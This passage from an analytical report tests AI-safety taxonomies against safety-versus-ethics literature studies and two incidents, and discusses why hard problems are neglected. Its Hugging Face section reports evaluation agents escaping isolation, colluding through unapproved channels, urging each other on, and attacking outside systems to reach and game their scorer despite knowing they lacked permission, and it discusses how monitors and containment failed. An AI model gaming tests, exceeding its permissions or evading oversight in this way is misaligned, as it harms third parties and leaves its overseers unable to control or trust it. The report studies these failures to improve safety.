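| Noise and outliers | 110 | A classifier that fails on mislabelled or corrupted data |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 | A model whose workings nobody can inspect |
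| System misspecification | 66 | Designers who misunderstand what the system needs to do |
| Lack of control enforcement | 57 | An agent whose goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 | An agent that tries dangerous actions while learning |
| Adversarial attack | 49 | An attacker who poisons the training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | 47 | Conditions that change after training |
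| Undesirable behaviour | 20 | An agent that bypasses its own reward signal |

The counts add up to 475 because some papers address more than one risk. Developing an algorithm and testing it on data was the most common kind of work, with 115 papers. Another 86 papers trained or tested agents in simulation, 21 were on mechanistic interpretability, 15 were purely philosophical, and only seven tested a system in the real world.

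The papers that directly discuss existential risk were all in the smallest group, and made up only some of its 20 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that the literature doesn't fit the common association of AI safety mainly with existential risk. They think this association could put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public, and turn people who doubt predictions of existential risk against safety measures in general. They don't mean to diminish the importance of existential risk.

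The review shows that a lot of research on making AI safe has little to do with extinction. As Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, it can't show how large a part existential risk plays in the field as a whole, because it left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place.

The search terms also shaped the result. "Robust" brings in a lot of ordinary machine learning on noisy data, which was the largest group, but the query had no term for fairness, discrimination or privacy. Privacy still came up in two of the eight types, but none is about discrimination or job loss. So although the review argues for a wider field, it widened the field mostly toward engineering.

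### Safety papers and ethics papers

The same two researchers compared the safety literature with the AI ethics literature in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, first published in March 2026 and since revised. They sampled 1,775 ethics papers, from the two main AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 safety papers. No conference publishes only safety research, so for the safety papers they started from their earlier collection and added papers, including preprints, from 35 organisations and from individual researchers. One of them read every paper's title and abstract and assigned up to three detailed categories, first from a list for the paper's own field and then from a combined list.

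| | Mostly in ethics papers | Mostly in safety papers | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | No way to contest an automated decision; management by algorithm; data collection without consent | AI systems that improve themselves; tampering with reward signals; collusion between agents | Opaque models; unreliable benchmarks; weak governance; malicious use |
| Mitigations | Designing systems with the people they affect; measuring fairness across overlapping groups | Circuit analysis; monitoring a model's written reasoning | Learning human values; resisting attacks; auditing; explaining outputs |

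The division isn't entirely consistent. The paper lists machine unlearning, which makes a model forget part of its training data, as a method exclusive to safety, but later as a shared one. Still, the warehouse worker's problem and damage to public knowledge fall clearly on the ethics side. Damage to public knowledge has its own category in the ethics list, with 85 uses, and the main headings for safety include nothing similar.

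Safety and ethics researchers can also ask different questions about the same topic. When a system's input data no longer resembles its training data, safety researchers mostly ask whether performance drops, while ethics researchers ask whether the system becomes unfair to some group. A taxonomy based on either field's literature would include the topic but might miss the other field's research on it.

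For the revised version, a language model scored each paper on how directly it engages with the other field's positions and how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. It scored 95.4 percent of the papers low on both. This sounds worse than it is, because a paper proposing a new fairness metric has no particular reason to discuss loss of control, and the study doesn't compare this result with other pairs of neighbouring fields.

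About 31 percent of the 59 papers that scored high on both measures deal with moral reasoning, such as whose values a system should follow. None of the 59 deals with robustness to attacks, compared with about 20 percent of the papers that scored low on both. Researchers who bring the two fields together therefore do so mostly in work on values and very little in engineering.

These scores are somewhat uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but only after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, which is a weaker check than an independent one.

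In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller study who works with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched keywords from only one field. By this measure, 2,959 papers were pure ethics, 2,874 were pure safety, and 609 were mixed. Sorting only the safety papers in this sample would therefore leave out an ethics literature of about the same size.

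Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of co-author links joined people in the same category. They could connect 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author through five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5 percent when they assigned the field labels at random.

They also warn that the two fields depend on a few people to connect them, since the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. The figure was still 52.9 percent when the labels were shuffled, so most of that dependence comes from the shape of the co-author network. The divide in collaboration seems real, but many people have worked in both fields, since just over half of the authors with at least two papers had matched keywords from both.

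### A rule for borderline papers

Anyone counting safety papers needs a clear definition of safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks AI research in its Research Almanac, needed one that staff could apply consistently. It defined safety research as work that tries to make AI systems do their intended jobs in real-world conditions with "minimal adverse side effects". Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used this definition to label articles, and ETO used the labels to develop a classifier that sorts the rest.

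The detailed rules largely determine which research counts as safety research. For example, if the makers of a credit-scoring system don't say what they intend, the analysts assume they don't intend to discriminate illegally, so research on preventing such discrimination counts. Side effects count only if they follow directly from what a deployed system does. The analysts exclude articles whose argument or relevance to AI is unclear.

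Here is how some borderline papers would probably fare under those rules and under the Safety Conception:

| Paper | Almanac rules | Safety Conception |
|---|---|---|
| A method for making AI systems follow utilitarian values | In | In, if it aims to reduce harm |
| An argument that developers should prefer utilitarian ethics | Out | In, if it aims to reduce harm |
| A study of how widespread AI could destabilise governments | Out | In, if it aims to prevent this |
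| A technique for training models without exposing private data | Usually out | In |
| A proposal to license very large training runs | Less likely to be in | In |
| An AI tool that detects human hackers | Out | Out |

ETO excludes research agendas, so even *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might not count as safety research. It also excludes the use of machine learning for cyberdefence, which Hendrycks and colleagues listed under systemic safety in 2021.

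ETO calls its definition "broad by design", and it includes bias and explainability, which narrower definitions often leave out. But the rule about direct effects excludes most research on structural risk. A taxonomy built from the Almanac's articles would have nearly nothing under structural risk, whether its other headings named methods or risks. A reader could easily mistake that gap for a lack of research.

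### The case for a narrower field

The usual objection to a wide definition of AI safety is that it makes the label useless for choosing work. A newcomer who wants to prevent an engineered pandemic learns very little from a label that also covers hate speech and energy use. Merging the lists in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* would produce 116 detailed risks and 149 mitigations before duplicates were removed. One category, bias in automated decision-making, has 843 uses. If everyone adopted the merged label, the number of "AI safety papers" could roughly double even if nobody wrote a new paper on loss of control.

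A second worry is that a wide field spreads money and attention too thinly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that research on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and that funders should still choose it if it prevents more harm than the alternatives. But they also suspect it won't have more merit, so someone who thinks catastrophe is the most important danger can reasonably doubt that widening the field would leave priorities unchanged.

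Their answer also depends on funders being able to compare very different projects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that research on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. They use this as an argument against the narrow definition, but in a wide field it could lead funders to choose a well-measured study of a current product over speculative work on future systems, even when the speculative work matters more. A narrow field gives speculative work some protection from that competition.

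Each side accuses the other of wasting effort. *Mind the Gap!* describes a "Distraction Argument", that concern about unlikely catastrophes takes resources from people whom AI already harms, and a "Scoping Argument", that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too general for an engineer to act on. Neither argument settles whether the safety field should include ethics. Someone who accepts the Distraction Argument could want ethics included so that it gets a share of the field's money, or kept separate with its own funding. *Bridging the Gap* also accepts that separate communities may do better work without a forced synthesis.

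Part of the dispute comes from using the label "safety" for two purposes. Someone checking a list for omissions needs a broad definition, while someone choosing a project is better off with a narrow one. Both could use the same list if its makers stated its scope and named the related research they left out.

That wouldn't help a government that has to decide which "AI safety experts" to invite to advise on a law. The argument for the wide definition is strongest here, because under the Catastrophic Conception officials would have no reason to hear from anyone who studies the warehouse worker's software, however much that person knows about preventing harm.

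It's doubtful, though, that anyone can settle the boundary before sorting starts. CSET staff refined ETO's definition over several rounds of trying it on real articles, so they worked out what counted as safety partly by sorting papers.

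## Two real incidents placed in each kind of taxonomy

Real incidents are a harder test of a taxonomy than invented cases, which can be written to fit its headings. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that spies had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in a hacking campaign. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and the tool did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

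The espionage campaign is clearly misuse when sorted by risk, because people with bad intent got a model to do harm that its developer didn't want. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) also treats it as misuse, and comes from a team that investigates misuse. All the remedies for misuse in Google DeepMind's plan apply: testing what the model can do, restricting access, watching for suspicious use and making the model harder to manipulate.

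Even this simple case is easy to place only in a taxonomy sorted by risk. A taxonomy sorted by method separates the same remedies, as Plaut's does by putting them under red-teaming, security and runtime monitoring. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* excludes misuse.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began as a safety test. In July 2026, OpenAI used a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that act through software tools, on the exercises. OpenAI turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

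About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR with Redwood Research. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

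The agents were trying to cheat on the test. METR had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and found that 97 were trying to get access to the program that would score their work, or information about it. They expected the scorer to check whether they had reached their answers in the permitted way. It didn't, and most already had an answer that would have passed, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

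### Trying DeepMind's four areas

OpenAI told the agents to hack only a particular program through a particular flaw, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, so the case lacks the malicious user that *misuse* requires. A reader who looked under misuse would still find one relevant safeguard, the filters that stop OpenAI's public models from helping with hacking, which can work regardless of who wanted the harm. METR thinks these filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it didn't test this.

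Some agents also gave each other bad instructions, much as a malicious user might. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Someone who ruled out misuse because no person was behind the attack could easily miss these instructions between agents.

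*Misalignment* fits the attack best, because DeepMind's definition requires the system to cause harm knowingly and against its developer's intent. METR found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack joined in. A few agents refused on ethical grounds.

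The evidence about what the agents knew has weaknesses. METR often checked samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, and it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though agents running on that model took part in the attack. But METR worried that the model's summaries were too charitable to the agents. If they were, the agents may have understood more than the summaries suggest, which would strengthen the case for misalignment.

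A reader who accepts this label would want to fix the training. OpenAI found that cheating and probing for weaknesses had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded some of it. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation comes only from OpenAI.

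Early coverage made the breach sound more like what DeepMind calls a *mistake*. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's findings count against this reading, because although the agents were wrong about the scorer, many knew they lacked permission for the attack. The agent that received the "GO" message is the best candidate for a mistake, since it may have believed that another agent could authorise the attack. The fix would then be to teach models whose permission counts.

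About 700 agents acting together sounds like a *structural risk*. METR judges that the group reached milestones a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time. Someone who started from this label would study how agents divide up work and adopt each other's goals, a useful topic that the other three labels don't suggest.

DeepMind's definition is narrower, though, because it excludes harm that better alignment or safety controls for one system would have prevented. Nearly all these agents were copies of one model, and the definition doesn't specify how to count copies. If they count as one system, retraining or monitoring that model might have prevented the breach, in which case it wasn't structural. If they count as 700 systems, fixing any one of them would have made little difference, so the breach could still be structural.

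None of the four areas covers poor decisions by the developer. DeepMind defines misuse and misalignment by whether harm goes against the developer's intent, regardless of whether the developer was careful. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that an investigation focused on the model's behaviour could build the company's defence. They have a point, since METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. OpenAI's technical report does discuss failures in its own controls and response, but the company chose what to include. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now looking into the incident, and the word "misalignment" doesn't cover much of what they need to find out.

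### Trying the method headings

Method headings divide the same incident into repairs that a team could start on. Under *evaluation design*, the obvious problem is that some of the exercises were impossible. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Task for task, then, the unsolved ones came up more than 40 times as often as the rest:

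$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the others. A researcher in this area would remove the broken tasks or give agents an acceptable way to stop. Either change would probably have made the breach less likely, but it wouldn't make the agents safe when they met an impossible task elsewhere.

*Containment* means keeping a system inside the environment where its developer put it. The remedy under this heading is better isolation, and OpenAI is adding several independent layers of it so that a single failure won't let agents out. Isolation helps whatever the agents' motives are, which makes it attractive when nobody can yet explain their behaviour, but it doesn't change what they will try next time.

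The main *monitoring* failure was that OpenAI already had tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble but wasn't running them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran this check with hindsight. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, a security tool had flagged earlier activity by agents in the same kind of evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

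The remaining two headings, *training incentives* and *multi-agent work*, overlap here. OpenAI trains some models to share tasks through an official collaboration tool, and believes that agents generalised from this to making contact through unapproved channels. It is now building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Plaut lists reward hacking and multi-agent alignment under separate topics, so a team that read only one of those entries would miss part of the explanation.

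These headings give more practical direction than "misalignment" does, but they don't convey why the incident alarmed people. Someone reading about broken tasks and network isolation might take it for a serious but ordinary IT failure. Observers called it the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

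RTTNews' *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026) describes researchers who disagreed at the time about how to classify the breach. One group saw a cybersecurity failure and wanted stronger containment, while another saw an alignment problem and wanted better training. OpenAI published its first announcement under "Security", but *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that OpenAI initially understood the breach "primarily as a security issue" and later recognised that misaligned strategies had driven it. The company's plan of action now covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

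### The two incidents side by side

| Taxonomy | 2025 espionage campaign | 2026 Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's risk areas | Misuse | Misalignment, with some features of the other three |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malicious use | Malfunctions |
| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | Cyber offence | Cyber offence and loss of control |
| Plaut's research areas | Red-teaming, security, runtime monitoring | Those three, plus reward hacking and multi-agent alignment |
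| Shallow Review, 2025 | Out of scope | Control, evaluations, work on many agents |

These placements, and the judgements about where each label falls short, are this report's interpretation. OpenAI and METR both describe the agents' behaviour as misaligned, but neither applied DeepMind's definitions.

Of the three lists sorted by risk, only the EU Code clearly puts both incidents under the same heading. This helps defenders, because an intrusion looks much the same to the victim whoever is behind it. Booth notes that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI also expects criminals and other attackers to use groups of agents like these deliberately, which would make the methods seen in the second incident a misuse problem.

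A developer has more reason to keep the incidents apart, because a fix for one could make the other worse. OpenAI wants to train agents to stay within the task and permissions they were given. That would have helped in July 2026, but an agent that reliably sticks to its task could also be more useful to a spy who gives it a harmful one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this tradeoff between alignment and misuse. Better containment would have helped at OpenAI without helping the spies.

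A single incident can show that a definition is unclear or that a taxonomy has no heading for something, but two incidents can't show how often a taxonomy fails. Both of these were computer intrusions involving large companies that investigated at length and published their findings. A slow harm, such as the gradual loss of people's influence to AI systems, would test other headings. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to keep systematic logs. Sorting those incidents would better test the headings for misbehaving agents, but it would reveal little about economic or political harms.

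### Who looks after the security of a safety test

It's hard to say which heading should have covered the security of the evaluation itself. In Plaut's list, it could go under security or evaluation. But his security group includes jailbreaks, in which people attack a model, whereas here the models attacked the systems around them. In the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, control is the closest heading because it assumes that a model might try to sabotage its developer. But the review leaves out secure data centres, and OpenAI's problem was partly with ordinary infrastructure.

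In DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues treat system-level security as a second line of defence against misalignment, meant to limit the harm if training fails. But they put tests of dangerous capabilities under misuse, and ExploitGym was such a test. A team preparing to run it would naturally start with the misuse chapter, but the advice on containing the model would be in the misalignment chapter.

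Taxonomies also tend to present evaluations as a remedy, but this evaluation created the danger, because OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards on very capable models and given them hacking tasks.

Responsibility was unclear inside OpenAI too. OpenAI says an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it didn't realise how significant those messages were, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The company's security monitoring raised the alert that led to the discovery only on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

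In its technical report, OpenAI writes that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It doesn't claim that the categories caused the delay, and staff might have let the tests continue under any label. OpenAI promises to specify which teams must respond to misaligned behaviour and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a rule can prevent a lot of harm, but someone looking for a research project in a list of techniques probably wouldn't find it.

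## Do problems without a ready method drop out of research?

A researcher who came across the question of who can stop a test run might still avoid it, because no known technique would let her start and show a result within months. Many people in AI safety think researchers abandon problems like this even when everyone knows about them. If they're right, adding headings to a taxonomy won't get researchers to return to these problems.

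Counting how many researchers work on each problem over time could settle part of this question. Whether they are wrong to leave some problems depends on how important those problems are and whether anyone could solve them.

### Kuhn and undone science

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described something similar in *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that most scientists spend their careers on puzzles, problems that test their skill and that they can assume have a solution. They can assume this because of their field's paradigm, the body of solved examples and tools that its members share. A puzzle doesn't have to be important. Pressing problems such as finding a cure for cancer or creating a lasting peace often aren't puzzles, because they may have no solution. Kuhn wrote that a paradigm can even "insulate the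 community" from socially important problems that nobody can state in terms of its tools.

Kuhn saw some benefit in leaving such problems aside. He thought scientists make rapid progress partly because they concentrate on problems they should be able to solve if they are ingenious enough, and he warned that other problems can distract them.

Sociologists such as Scott Frickel and David Hess have a more political explanation for missing research, which they call "undone science". *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine* gives their definition as research that funders and scientists have left undone or unfinished, but that social movements or civil society groups often consider worth doing. Hess has in mind people who try to document a technology's risks and find that nobody has paid for the studies they need, while industry has funded plenty of research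 supporting the technology's safety.

Undone science may already have a good method, so the neglect of a problem doesn't show that a method is missing. For example, residents who want to know what a factory puts into their air need ordinary instruments and someone to pay for them. According to *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, Hess proposes setting aside some public research money for a competition to identify undone science. That could work well for the factory, but it would do less for a problem that nobody knows how to begin.

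### Wentworth's two explanations

John Wentworth (2024), an alignment researcher, applied a version of this argument to AI safety in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He thinks most of the field works on what is easy instead of on what might decide whether humanity survives. He calls this streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. Khurana (2023), in *Streetlight Effects*, treats the same habit as a bias in what scientists in general choose to study.

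Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each with a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even if something has fooled the sensors people rely on. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate and produces some small, tangible results, so his funders keep paying him to continue. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but they can hardly measure whether it helps humanity survive. If this happens to enough people, most of the field ends up on problems like Bob's.

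Researchers don't have to be foolish to choose easy problems, and Wentworth even allows that these might turn out to be the right ones. People who stay on harder problems need some protection from the pressure to show results. A comment on *AI doing philosophy AI generating hands* lists agency, financial stability and a disregard for status as requirements for working on neglected topics like metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress).

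Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because he also sees newcomers avoid hard problems before trying them. His example is Carol, who notices that tampering with sensors could destroy the feedback researchers use to check their work. She wonders for a few seconds whether she could do without that feedback, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier. Afterwards she might justify this by saying that she is solving a simplified version, or that her work will help near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest. But Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider the matter at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

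This "flinching away" is much harder to test than selection. Wentworth admits that he is speculating about other people's thoughts. The closest he comes to evidence is a workshop on the puzzle game Baba Is You, where participants apparently kept adding an assumption and then claiming that the puzzle was impossible without it. He also says that someone who flinches will always find another rationalisation, which means that no reason Carol gave, even a good one, could count against his theory.

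### Selection in numbers

A small model with invented numbers shows how strong the selection effect could be. Suppose 50 newcomers a year start on each of two problems, one easy and one hard. In any year, a researcher has a 60 percent chance of a result on the easy problem and a 5 percent chance on the hard one. Anyone who goes a year without a result leaves.

Let $N$ be the number of newcomers a year, $p$ the yearly chance of a result, and $E$ the number of experienced researchers, meaning those who have lasted at least a year. In a steady state, the people who succeed this year are next year's experienced researchers, so

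$$E = p\,(E + N), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad E = \frac{pN}{1-p}$$

This is $0.6 \times 50 / 0.4 = 75$ for the easy problem and $0.05 \times 50 / 0.95$, or about 2.6, for the hard one.

Researchers on the easy problem are 12 times as likely to get a result in a given year as those on the hard one, but the easy problem has about 28 times as many experienced researchers, because everyone has to succeed again each year to stay. Counting newcomers, 125 people work on the easy problem in a given year and about 53 on the hard one. A survey of what people are working on would therefore show a fairly modest gap, while a survey of results would show a much larger one, since the easy problem produces 75 results a year and the hard one produces two or three.

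Changing the assumptions shows what different remedies might do:

| Assumption | Experienced researchers, easy problem | Experienced researchers, hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 75 | 2.6 |
| Four in five newcomers to the hard problem flinch and join the easy one | 135 | 0.5 |
| New recruits have a 30 percent yearly chance on the hard problem | 75 | 21 |
| Funders judge everyone after three years instead of one | About 2,200 | 25 |

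Wentworth proposes recruiting people like those in the third row. He blames the field's recruitment through university clubs in the effective altruism movement, and wants people with roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, who he says tend to see a way into the core problems. He also wants them to form a mostly separate community whose members would reward progress on those problems. The model can't be used to test whether physicists have a better chance, but a better chance makes a large difference to its results.

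Waiting three years before each review also helps, because a researcher on the hard problem has about a 14 percent chance of getting at least one result in that time. But almost everyone on the easy problem would then survive every review, which produces the unrealistic figure of 2,200. A real field would run out of jobs before reaching that number, and funders would have to choose whom to keep.

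The model leaves out how important each problem is, so it gives 75 and 2.6 whether the hard problem is worthless or civilisation depends on it. Selection would therefore produce a lopsided field, but we can't tell from the lopsidedness whether the field has its priorities wrong. The model also predicts that a hard problem will shrink, not that it will disappear. Agent foundations, with ten outputs in Arb Research's 2025 review, looks like a problem that has stayed small.

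### Legible problems and solvable problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025), a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily see and understand it. He expects them not to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while a legible problem appears unsolved, but thinks they may well go ahead if the problem is illegible to them.

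Dai argues that work on legible problems can therefore do harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's leaders are waiting to deploy a system until researchers fix jailbreaks, which will take six years, and that an illegible problem will take five. If extra researchers cut the time for jailbreaks to three years, the company deploys two years before anyone has solved the illegible problem, and its leaders don't know that a problem remains. Dai concludes that, for someone worried about existential risk, making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

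Dai adds that problems leaders can't see are more likely to be illegible to researchers and funders too, and so to be neglected. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) lists candidates, including decision theory, the nature of ethics, and the possibility that AI will give people power that corrupts their values. Another is AI philosophical competence, meaning how well AI systems reason about philosophical questions. He thinks people will need philosophically competent AI both to help with safety research and to avoid catastrophic philosophical errors once AI is more capable.

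Dai wonders why so few people work on this. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he accepts that tractability may be a concern, but says more people should at least talk about the problem to raise the alarm. When a reader asked in the comments on *Problems I've tried to legibilize* whether anyone outside the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made progress on the problems he lists, Dai could think of few examples.

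It's easy to run "illegible" together with "no ready method", but a problem can be one without the other:

| | Researchers have a ready method | Researchers have no ready method |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders readily understand the problem | Jailbreaks | Permanent mass unemployment |
| Leaders don't readily understand it | People's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good | AI philosophical competence |

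The placements are debatable. Dai's list includes the tendency to neglect risks, but psychologists could study that with ordinary experiments, so a lack of technique doesn't explain why it is obscure to leaders. Any minister can understand mass unemployment, but nobody has a technique that would settle what to do about it.

If Dai persuades leaders that AI philosophical competence is important, they might delay a release, and funders might offer grants. But a researcher who takes one of those grants will still have no obvious way to start, and if her funder wants results within a year, she will probably leave, as Alice did.

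### Whether leaders would wait

Dai's argument depends on leaders holding back a system when they can see that something is wrong with it. One commenter called this "the halt assumption" and doubted it, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. Another commenter thought that people with the right incentives can fail to notice even obvious problems. If leaders deploy regardless, solving a legible problem doesn't make them deploy sooner, and the case against working on it mostly fails. Explaining the obscure problems to them also becomes less useful.

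The Hugging Face breach fits both views to some extent. OpenAI resumed its evaluations after one of its teams had noticed the agents' messages, which looks like a company carrying on despite a known problem. But the leaders involved hadn't grasped what the messages meant, so the problem was legible to one team and not to the people making the decision. Legibility has to be specified for particular people, which Dai's simple division leaves out. (He does say that it is really a spectrum.)

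The same sceptic suggested that legibility may correlate with importance. If so, Dai's advice would send scarce researchers away from urgent work. Many obscure problems may be neglected for good reason. Dai's list lets readers argue about this case by case, but it doesn't rank the problems or estimate the value of solving each.

### The case for working on easier problems

A forum member who later reviewed Wentworth's post thought that much of what he calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. In the invented example, a year's work is 12 times as likely to produce a result on the easy problem, so an extra researcher should choose the hard problem only if a result there is worth more than 12 times as much. Many researchers who go where they can make progress may have made roughly this judgement, and may be right. But the selection process would leave the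 same 2.6 people on the hard problem even if a result there were worth 1,000 times as much, so the reviewer needs to show that people weigh importance, not just that they work on tractable problems.

Wentworth's argument has the opposite gap. He claims that streetlighting has won but says he will "mostly take that claim as given", and he directs doubters to other posts because a full case would run to hundreds of pages. His post therefore explains a pattern it doesn't establish. The reviewer also says he is wrong about some facts that anyone could check, such as the technical background of people on MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. A second reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but thought people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without directly trying to solve the central problem.

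Easier problems can also be prerequisites for harder ones. Dai reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a version of this argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers may first need to align current models, a problem any company understands, to gain the knowledge and skills to work on the more obscure problem of aligning much more capable systems. Dai would dispute the details of this dependency and would ask Christiano whether aiming at still more obscure problems would be safer and more valuable.

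I find the argument about prerequisites persuasive as a reason not to dismiss easy work in general. Researchers who trained language models to predict the next word didn't appear to be working on general intelligence, and many critics said so at the time. But a researcher can use the argument to excuse almost anything unless she says what the easier work is a prerequisite for and what she would do next. Someone who has spent ten years on prerequisites without trying the harder problem is in much the same position as Bob.

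### Problems that more researchers may not solve in time

Michael Dickens doubts that recruiting more people would be enough. Dickens (2025), in *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, is concerned with problems that would remain even if developers could align their systems. He lists eight:

- misuse
- AI that takes animals' interests into account
- the welfare of AI systems
- extreme suffering caused by conflict
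- gradual disempowerment
- permanent mass unemployment
- malevolent actors
- moral error

People have written research agendas on all of these, so they haven't dropped out of research. Dickens's claim is that if transformative AI arrives within a decade, ordinary research won't solve them first. Researchers on such problems can't tell how far they have got, and he can think of comparable philosophical problems that have seen very little progress in 300 years. Failing at even one of them could also be catastrophic. If each of the eight had an 80 percent chance of being solved in time, independently of the rest, the chance of solving all eight would be

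$$0.8^8 \approx 0.17$$

and Dickens would consider 80 percent wildly optimistic.

He discusses four alternatives: research into which topics would help with all the problems at once, a pause in frontier AI development, building human-level AI first and using it to solve the problems, and steering a future superintelligence towards solving them. He prefers a pause, though he doubts anyone can achieve one. As far as he knows, nobody works full-time on steering AI towards good philosophy.

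One commenter replied that most of the eight aren't so mysterious. For example, making AI systems care about animals is more a question of governance than of research. Another pointed out that at least half a dozen companies and a dozen governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and social scientists, and none has. Both replies weaken the link between slow progress and a missing method. If nobody has tried a large effort, 300 years of slow progress in philosophy is weak evidence about what one would achieve. Still, if Dickens is right about the timing, having few researchers on these problems could be a sensible response to their difficulty, even though the problems are as important as anything in the field.

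### Why biologists ignore many genes

None of these writers offers much data. Genetics is a better place to look, because biologists have a nearly complete list of human genes and can count the ones nobody studies. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, combined 36 sources of data on genes. For each gene they collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features, such as its length and the amount of its protein found in cells. They trained a statistical model on 90 percent of the 12,948 genes with complete data and used it to predict the number of publications on the other 10 percent. They repeated this at least 400 times with different random splits.

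The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Using only 15 of the features gave a correlation of 0.61, and biologists had already suspected that all 15 affect how easily a gene can be studied with traditional methods. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of publications on related genes in other species, such as mice and flies, the correlation rose to 0.87. Researchers evidently choose problems that they already have a method for studying, or at least did when they chose these genes.

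Importance only partly explained how much attention genes received. The most-studied genes were about three to five times more likely to show genetic evidence of importance to health, but they received about 13 times as much attention as the least-studied genes.

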